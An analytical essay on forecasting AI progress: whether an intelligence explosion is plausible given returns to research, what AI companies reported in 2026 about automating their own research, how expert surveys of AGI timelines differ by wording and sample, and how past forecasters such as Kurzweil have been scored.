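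That ideas become harder to find is true, but it is not enough to rule out an explosion. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is just over four doublings of effort. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times over the same period. The returns were therefore around 5, even though each improvement required much more work than the last. (This calculation counts researchers but not the increasingly expensive factories, so it overstates what research achieved alone.)

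Thorstad argues that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains, for example in chess ratings. One reply is that whether gains look steady depends on the scale used to measure them. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating multiplies the odds. The choice of scale cancels out in the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, because they ask how much additional research a more capable AI can do. Thorstad could still be right if large gains in ability add little to research.

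He also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who supposed in 2010 that a more intelligent machine could design a proportionately more intelligent successor. Nothing in the definition of intelligence guarantees this. In the model, Chalmers's supposition amounts to assuming that λ will not fall below β as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the quantities in their model may change, so a period of acceleration could end.

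Thorstad is right that Good was not justified in saying there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But since 2024 the evidence has improved enough to make an explosion more than a philosophical possibility. Estimates of the returns close to 1 neither establish that it will happen nor give good reason to rule it out.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright calculated the figure by dividing the company's work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported the figure itself, used its own models to make the ratings, and published only totals, so outsiders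 cannot check the ratings.

A jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months is large, but it doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If Claude finished that 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to finish half of the work instantly, although it can also help people with the parts it doesn't lead.

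In a survey Anthropic reported in April 2026, staff put their productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model at about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that calculation and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. If that guess is right, a real fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its rate of progress, so one of the company's two figures is probably wrong.

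The fourfold figure is the more doubtful one because it comes from a survey of staff, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but staff may still misjudge how much they help.

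OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not require a particular success rate. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI made the measurements itself and used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded.

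By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time, so an agent that fails all day counts as much as one that succeeds. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI had bought many more chips. It cautions that its overall progress probably won't grow as fast as these figures.

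AI has produced its most impressive results on tasks with a clear score. Shivam cites a test at Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made training code run about 52 times as fast on average, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In another experiment, on an AI safety problem, Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two researchers working for about a week closed 23 percent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up this kind of work first, and the gains may be much smaller in research where success is hard to check.

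### Whether progress has sped up

A rising share of automated work does not by itself show that progress is getting faster. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. Even with such an AI, progress could slow down if λ is smaller than β. To show that AI is speeding up progress, researchers have to measure the rate of progress itself and rule out other causes.

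AI progress sped up in 2024, and Epoch AI dates a 90 percent increase in the growth rate of its capabilities index to that April. But this was before AI agents did much research, and it roughly coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Since then the index has risen at a fairly steady rate, even while automation at Anthropic and OpenAI increased sharply in 2026, which is evidence against a large acceleration so far. It is weaker evidence about the near future, because the results of research done in August may not appear in a released model until months later.

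Mythos Preview briefly looked like the beginning of an acceleration. On Anthropic's version of the index, it scored about eight points more than a model released two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows that the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the supposed change begins. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may also have scored so much higher because it was a larger model, in which case later models would not necessarily make similar gains. The writer Ramez Naam compared it with public scores and found a smaller jump, although *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes a possible error in his graph.

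Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI companies are to an acceleration that would continue without more people or chips. They estimate from past data that the returns to research are about 1 and that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubled research effort, or increased it by about 15 percent for each point.

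Cunningham and colleagues compared this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity really rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 percent per point. The researchers think even this is an overestimate, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it is getting stronger.

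Their conclusion could easily change with better data. To get returns of 1, they assumed that research effort and software efficiency both triple every year. They also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Growth that fast would raise the returns to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculated for Anthropic. But if productivity only doubled over the 16 points, it rose by about 4 percent a point, which is below the threshold under either assumption.

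### Superintelligence within a year

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. That wording makes 2027 the earliest date these experts consider possible, and the date they consider most likely could be years later.

In the feedback model, forecasting a large speed-up within one year also requires strong assumptions. If the first doubling takes six months and λ = 1.2, software becomes about 4.5 times as efficient in a year, compared with 4 times without any acceleration, because the feedback loop has too little time to make much difference.

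Software efficiency could reach infinity within a year only if each doubling took at most half as long as the last, which would require λ to exceed β by at least 1. That is impossible if λ is at most 1 and ideas become harder to find. But superintelligence does not require infinite improvement, and the first doubling could be much shorter if automation immediately made research several times faster. Anyone who forecasts superintelligence for 2027 on these grounds needs evidence of such a sudden speed-up, or a reason to think that software only four or five times as efficient as today's would be superintelligent.

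## Reading surveys of experts

A survey puts the same questions to a whole group and counts everyone who answers, so it gives a better picture of what a field believes than a news report that "experts say" something, which may rest on three people who agreed. Donald Michie, a pioneer of British AI, ran an early survey in 1972 at a lecture series in London. Most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 such surveys in all. Their dates differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers ran the surveys. Four questions help to explain the differences.

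- Whom did the researchers invite? People at a conference on AGI may expect it sooner than people who work on computer vision.
- Who answered? If six out of seven ignore the invitation, the seventh may be unusual.
- What exactly did the researchers ask? Two questions that seem to mean the same thing can produce very different dates.
- How did they combine the answers? The same set of replies can give several "average" dates.

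### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. The researchers asked in two ways when machines would be able to replace human labour.

Grace and colleagues say "high-level machine intelligence" exists when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, they told respondents to consider what is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

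The 1,714 people who answered about tasks collectively gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations reached 50 percent only in 2116. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts for occupations and tasks differ, but they suggest several reasons. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to do the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last automated. This may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have pictured physical work when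 thinking about occupations but not tasks.

Others may have taken "full automation" to mean that employers actually replace everyone. That mistake is easy to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that the estimate for full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which the question expressly ruled out. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, was drafted mainly by language models and checked by people.)

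The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for years or for probabilities. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they thought the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence, those who gave years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 was calculated by weighting both halves equally, so it lies between the first group's 2040 and the second group's 2057.

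Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when people who gave years had timelines 57 percent shorter. One possible reason is that asking for the year of a 90 percent chance assumes there is such a year. Nobody has shown which version of the question is more accurate.

The wording of a question can change answers far more when people estimate small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller.

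### Dates that move faster than the evidence

The fourth round of AI Impacts' survey took place in December 2024, but the results only came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the results. Both forecast dates moved closer again.

| Survey held in | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
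|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines to be able to do all tasks moved by 13 years, and the date for all occupations moved by 48. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. But the expected dates for the 32 particular tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, moved by an average of just one year.

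Zhang and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, the expected date for an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2058 to 2060. Researchers don't seem to reach their long-range dates by adding up what they expect of particular tasks.

The 2023 results contain another sign of this. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, by about 2050. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every task by about 2047, three years earlier. Different people answered the two questions and the wording differed, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, but the group's forecasts don't fit together well.

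Even the 2024 answers were 21 months old when they appeared. They predate the automation figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, so readers can't tell from them how those figures would have affected the respondents' views.

### One set of answers, several averages

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing the probability rising over time. They then averaged the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent, not the date the middle respondent gave. Suppose three researchers put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2040 at 95, 40 and 15 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the combined forecast is 2040, although two of the three think the milestone will probably take longer.

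Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the numbers that describe each curve, which is less sensitive to extreme answers. In their own survey, this choice hardly changed the 50 percent date but produced a steeper curve, with less probability on very early and very late dates. A reader interested in the 10 percent date therefore needs to know which method the researchers used.

Both teams fitted a type of curve that always approaches 100 percent, so it can't properly represent someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that machines will never match people.

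The mean and median of the same survey answers can differ by decades. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when there would be a 50 percent chance that a single AI system could do 99 percent of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answer was 50 years, but the mean was 106 years because a few people gave very distant dates. A journalist could have reported either 2068 or 2124 as the average.

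Fifteen of the 164 people who completed that survey gave at least one answer that meant "never". Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those answers out of their numerical analysis, which makes the median somewhat earlier. They could have included them in the median by treating "never" as later than any year.

A larger sample doesn't solve any of these problems. The 2023 survey had about four times as many respondents as the one before, which made the estimate of the average opinion more precise, but as Grace and colleagues point out, individual opinions had not converged.

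### AGI specialists and everyone else

The conferences in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey attracted different kinds of researcher. Of the complete responses, 119 came from ICML and IJCAI, which are large meetings on machine learning and AI in general. The other 45 came from a joint conference on human-level AI, which included the annual meeting of AGI specialists. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the groups, controlling for job, region and gender. The last column below shows their results converted to percentages.

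| What AI could do | Median time to even odds, all respondents | How much shorter at the human-level AI conference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of paid tasks, using any number of systems | 10 years | 31 percent |
| 90 percent, using any number of systems | 25 years | 49 percent |
| 90 percent, in one system | 32.5 years | 50 percent |
| 99 percent, using any number of systems | 50 years | 46 percent |
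| 99 percent, in one system | 50 years | 54 percent |

For the most demanding goal, someone at the human-level AI conference would typically give 23 years, compared with 50 for a similar person at the other two conferences. The difference for the easiest goal is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the differences for the other four goals are very unlikely to be. The table also shows that raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent of tasks doubled the median from 25 to 50 years.

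People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and to attend a meeting about it, so this doesn't mean that going to a conference changes anyone's mind. They may also know more about AGI, so the result doesn't show which group is right. Conference, job, region and gender together explained only about 6 to 16 percent of the variation in the dates, and people at the same conference still disagreed widely.

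Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that the AGI specialists were less uncertain, because they left fewer years between their 10 percent and 90 percent dates. But the specialists' dates were also closer. For 99 percent of tasks, their gap was shorter than everyone else's by about the same proportion as their forecast was, so they were about as uncertain as everyone else relative to how far ahead they were looking.

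The same divide affected a much-quoted 2012 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025). They combined 170 answers from four groups and got a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence. More than 40 percent of the answers came from people at AGI meetings, whose median was also 2040. The 29 respondents from the hundred most cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050. The combined figure therefore depends on how many people from each group replied.

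People outside the field don't always err in the same direction either. In a survey that Toby Walsh published in 2018, the median forecast was 2065 among 200 authors from AI conferences, 2061 among 101 robotics specialists, and 2039 among 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI. But on some recent questions the public expects slower progress than experts do, so a reader can't correct for lack of expertise by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

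Researchers' forecasts also vary with where they studied. In the 2023 survey, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. A survey with a different mix of countries could produce a different date even if nobody's opinion had changed.

### The people who didn't reply

AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting only people with strong views about AGI. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could find who had recently published at any of six leading venues, described the survey only vaguely, and offered $50 after a trial showed that payment brought more replies. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace complains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate it.

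Only 15 percent of the people the 2023 survey reached took part. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Low response rates are common in large surveys of specialists and don't prove that the results are biased. Grace and colleagues looked for differences between those who replied and those who didn't, and found none that would change the results much. But they could compare only things like career and country, not what the two groups think about AGI.

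Zhang and colleagues received replies from 20 percent of the researchers they contacted. Those who replied were cited less often than those who didn't, and more of them worked at universities.

The 2024 survey probably also underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because their employers publish less than they used to. This may well make its forecast dates later. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of these companies expect AGI within one to four years. But company staff, like Altman, have a financial interest as well as early access to new systems, so including more of them would not necessarily make the median more accurate.

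### A panel with a demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, surveys largely the same people each time, so a change in the results is more likely to mean that people changed their minds. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would exist. It set a high standard, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute would count this as having happened if most of the panel agreed that it had. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2100. Assuming AGI does exist by then, the median expert's date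 for it is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80 percent chance. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance (half of 80) by 2050, another 40 percent between then and 2100, and 20 percent later or never, although multiplying medians from two questions is only approximate. The year by which AGI is as likely as not would therefore be some time after 2050, so it would be a mistake to report the result as "experts expect AGI in 2050".

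A survey that uses a looser definition gives a very different impression. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent said such a system already exists, and another 43.7 percent expected one within five years. With so few respondents, chance alone could move the 22.3 percent by about 8 points either way. The two surveys would not be comparable even with a much larger sample, because doing "a wide range" of tasks is a much weaker requirement than doing every non-physical occupation.

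The institute also asked about something easier to measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 80 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. For the 8-hour mark, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037.

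The experts' short-term forecast is hard to reconcile with their prediction that AI will reach 8 hours in 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months, and at that pace AI would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. The answers may differ because some experts expect progress to slow down, or because the middle answers to the two questions come from different people.

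An earlier result from the panel shows that a summary can misstate the question a survey asked. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's description of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and reducing years of research to days or weeks. A reader objected that the institute had instead asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23 percent. The objection is sound, and the 23 percent is better read as a forecast of the panel's future opinions.

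### When experts argue it out

If experts disagree only because they have heard different arguments, a long discussion should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, but with questions about the danger of AI rather than its timing.

The first test was a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and the rest experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them for months in teams that eventually mixed both groups. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments, but few participants changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

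The institute then tried a more thorough discussion with a smaller group. In 2023 it brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still more than 160 times as high at the end. The participants calculated that finding out whether one of the most informative events had happened would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

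The two groups were closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would seriously harm humanity within a thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. This suggests that they disagreed partly about how quickly the world changes, which also matters for singularity forecasts. But 22 people are too few to represent their fields, especially since the institute chose them because they disagreed.

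These exercises show that averaging forecasts can mislead. The mean of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, which is far from either group's median. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that different definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### What researchers' opinions are worth

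Fisher and Severini object to surveys on more basic grounds. They argue that Bostrom's use of surveys gave singularity thinking "an air of scientific credibility", even though the experts surveyed had probably already absorbed that thinking. About 68 percent of the respondents in the survey he relied on came from conferences that he or Müller had helped to run, and only 31 percent of those invited replied. Fisher and Severini add that people who answer a survey about AGI probably already think the subject is worth taking seriously, a problem that Müller and Bostrom had acknowledged.

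This objection is strong against the 2012 survey and weaker against AI Impacts' later rounds, which invited thousands of researchers whether or not they were interested in AGI. But inviting more researchers wouldn't solve the problem if singularity ideas had spread through the whole AI community.

The 2023 survey offers a partial test. Grace and colleagues described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent thought it had about an even chance of being broadly right, as in 2016 and 2022. Asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years and 80 percent within thirty. They took the idea seriously, but most did not expect Good's rapid explosion. They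 had also changed their dates considerably after a year of striking new systems, which they would have had less reason to do if they were only repeating Kurzweil. (Publicity about AI may have influenced them too.)

A forecaster who treats a survey's date for high-level machine intelligence as a date for a singularity is assuming a rapid intelligence explosion, which the median respondent considered unlikely.

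Grace and colleagues note that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly, and that how much answers change with a question's wording is evidence against taking any particular answer as accurate. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, 41 of 157 experts gave a probability of 0 or 100 percent to at least one uncertain event in the next few years, which few careful forecasters would do.

The argument for listening to researchers anyway is that someone has to guess, and researchers know what current systems can do, which problems remain and how quickly earlier ones were solved. Averaging many rough guesses can also give a better estimate than most of the individual guesses. But this works only if people make different mistakes, and researchers who read the same papers and headlines probably make some of the same ones.

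Fisher and Severini are right that a survey can make a guess look like a measurement. AI Impacts measured opinion, and did so fairly well. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. Individual readers can similarly treat surveys as evidence of the range of informed opinion.

In 2023, researchers as a group gave a 10 percent chance to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027. They gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, or by 2116 when asked about occupations instead. That range includes most singularity forecasts. Someone who predicts human-level AI for 2045 can therefore say that many researchers consider it plausible, but not that the field has confirmed the date. Someone who predicts it for 2027 needs evidence that the researchers lacked when they answered, since they gave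 that date only a 10 percent chance.

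## Scoring a forecaster's past predictions

Many forecasters cite their past accuracy as a reason to believe them. Ray Kurzweil says that 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 were correct. Volunteers who graded the same predictions judged 42 percent correct, and the programmer Dan Luu, who graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, judged 7 percent correct. A track record can be good evidence, but readers need to know who scored it and how.

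### Rules for a fair score

The scorer should start with a complete list of the forecaster's predictions, or a random sample from that list. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right has been wrong 96 percent of the time but, as Luu points out, can still become famous for the 20. A critic can mislead people in the same way by listing only the failures.

Before checking any predictions, the scorer should also decide what will count as true, including how late an event may be and how many people must own something before it is "common". Several judges with nothing to gain from the result should grade each prediction.

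A forecaster's score means little without a baseline, such as the score of someone who always says "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". Comparing the two shows how much the forecaster adds. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. According to Luu, Caplan mostly bets against people who expect something dramatic, so he wins when little changes. He evidently knows which bets to accept, but his record doesn't show that he could foresee a great change.

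A forecast's direction and its date should be scored separately. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil expected this by 2029, so the date had slipped by 18 years in 15 years. Life expectancy had risen, as he predicted, but his dates were too unreliable to plan around. Pessimists move their dates too. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

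### Brier scores

When forecasters give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. For each prediction, the scorer takes the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The score is the average over all n predictions:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The example below uses two invented forecasters and five milestones.

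| Milestone | Reached? | Bold forecaster | Squared error | Cautious forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 3 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 4 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 5 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.18 | | 0.14 |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50 percent four times out of five, but the bold one has the worse score because of a single confident mistake. If the bold forecaster had given the second milestone 80 percent instead of 95, the score would have been 0.13, slightly better than the cautious forecaster's.

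Five predictions are far too few to rank anyone. With a few hundred, a scorer can also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events they call 70 percent likely should happen.

### Five gradings of one forecaster

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades. In January 2010 he wrote that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were right or nearly right, as the journalist John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. His longer defence that October, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), counted 147 predictions in the same book. *Kurzweil Takes on His Critics* (King, 2011) quotes the totals: 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His figure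 of 86 percent correct combines the first two groups. In January, Kurzweil had used "essentially correct" for predictions that would come true within a few years. Without that group, the figure is 78 percent.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Each volunteer received the statements in random order, graded at least ten, and counted a statement as true if it was true by 2011. A second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, graded the statements separately and much more harshly.

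In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown: 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent impossible to decide, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

Luu used a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited to support the 86 percent figure. He read each prediction literally and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 if he included some doubtful cases.

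| Judge | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong | Partly right or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% |
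| Luu | 59 for various dates | 7% | 93% | Left out |

(The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the judgements they made. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

### Why the scores differ

A forecaster's score depends partly on how the judges divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil gets half marks if these count as two predictions and none if they count as one.

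Some judges also read the predictions more generously than others. Kurzweil insisted that three-dimensional chips were already common in 2009. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey's forecast that they would have about 25 percent of the memory market by 2015, and only about 6 percent of the rest of the semiconductor market. When Kurzweil was challenged about displays built into eyeglasses, he replied that he had never said they would be common. Armstrong's volunteers could call a near miss "weakly true", while Luu gave near misses no credit.

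Kurzweil complained that critics pick out his few mistakes and ignore everything else. This was a fair reply to a blogger who had listed seven failures, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's volunteers, who graded the whole set.

It applies only partly to Luu. He didn't choose the list, but he says it is incomplete. The list leaves out both the failed forecast about life expectancy and Kurzweil's correct prediction in 1990 that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000.

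Luu also objects to how Armstrong combined the grades. Armstrong pooled all the judgements, although volunteers could skip statements. Luu averaged the grades for each statement about 2019 and found only 3 of the 105 closer to "true" than to "weakly true". His objection has some force for 2009, when one volunteer supplied almost a third of the judgements, although weighting volunteers equally hardly changed the result. It is weak for 2019, because 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement. Luu's test is also very strict. A statement that 29 people call true and five call false averages 1.6, so it fails.

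Armstrong's results better indicate how much someone in 1999 could have learned from the book. In those results, slightly under half of Kurzweil's predictions were right at ten years and about a quarter at twenty. Luu's 7 percent is closer to how often a reader could have relied on Kurzweil's exact words.

Neither score properly accounts for how hard each prediction was to get right. Luu found that the correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as that cochlear implants would be widely used. Of the statements about 2019, the volunteers gave the highest accuracy rating to the one that a human underclass would still exist. Kurzweil's admirers often say that in 1990 he foresaw an online society, but Rennie notes that in 1987 people in France were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. Some other correct predictions were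 much less obvious. One commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that few people in 1999 would have believed that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019.

Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was far better than chance, but when a reader asked how he had worked out the chance rate, he said it was a subjective impression. Another reader suggested getting a better baseline by asking non-experts which of a forecaster's new predictions they agree with, then checking years later whether the forecaster did better than they did.

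Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate his Brier score. If he had given every statement 90 percent and half had come true, he would have scored 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving every statement 50 percent. Armstrong's verdict that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment" seems right.

It also matters how late his predictions are. Perhaps everything he expects arrives ten years late, or everything takes twice as long as he thinks. His 1999 forecasts for 2009 can't be used to tell which, since they would come true in 2019 either way. His 1999 forecasts for 2019 would come true in 2029 in the first case and 2039 in the second. The singularity he predicted in 2005 for 2045 would arrive in 2055 or 2085. Some of his predictions may never come true.

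### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong also studied a much larger group of forecasters. For their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions published since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common, but many fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. These included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert and 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant now, while nobody can prove the forecast wrong until late in the forecaster's career.

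Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's rests on a mistake, though people still repeat it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column for how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Hans Moravec each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and said that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

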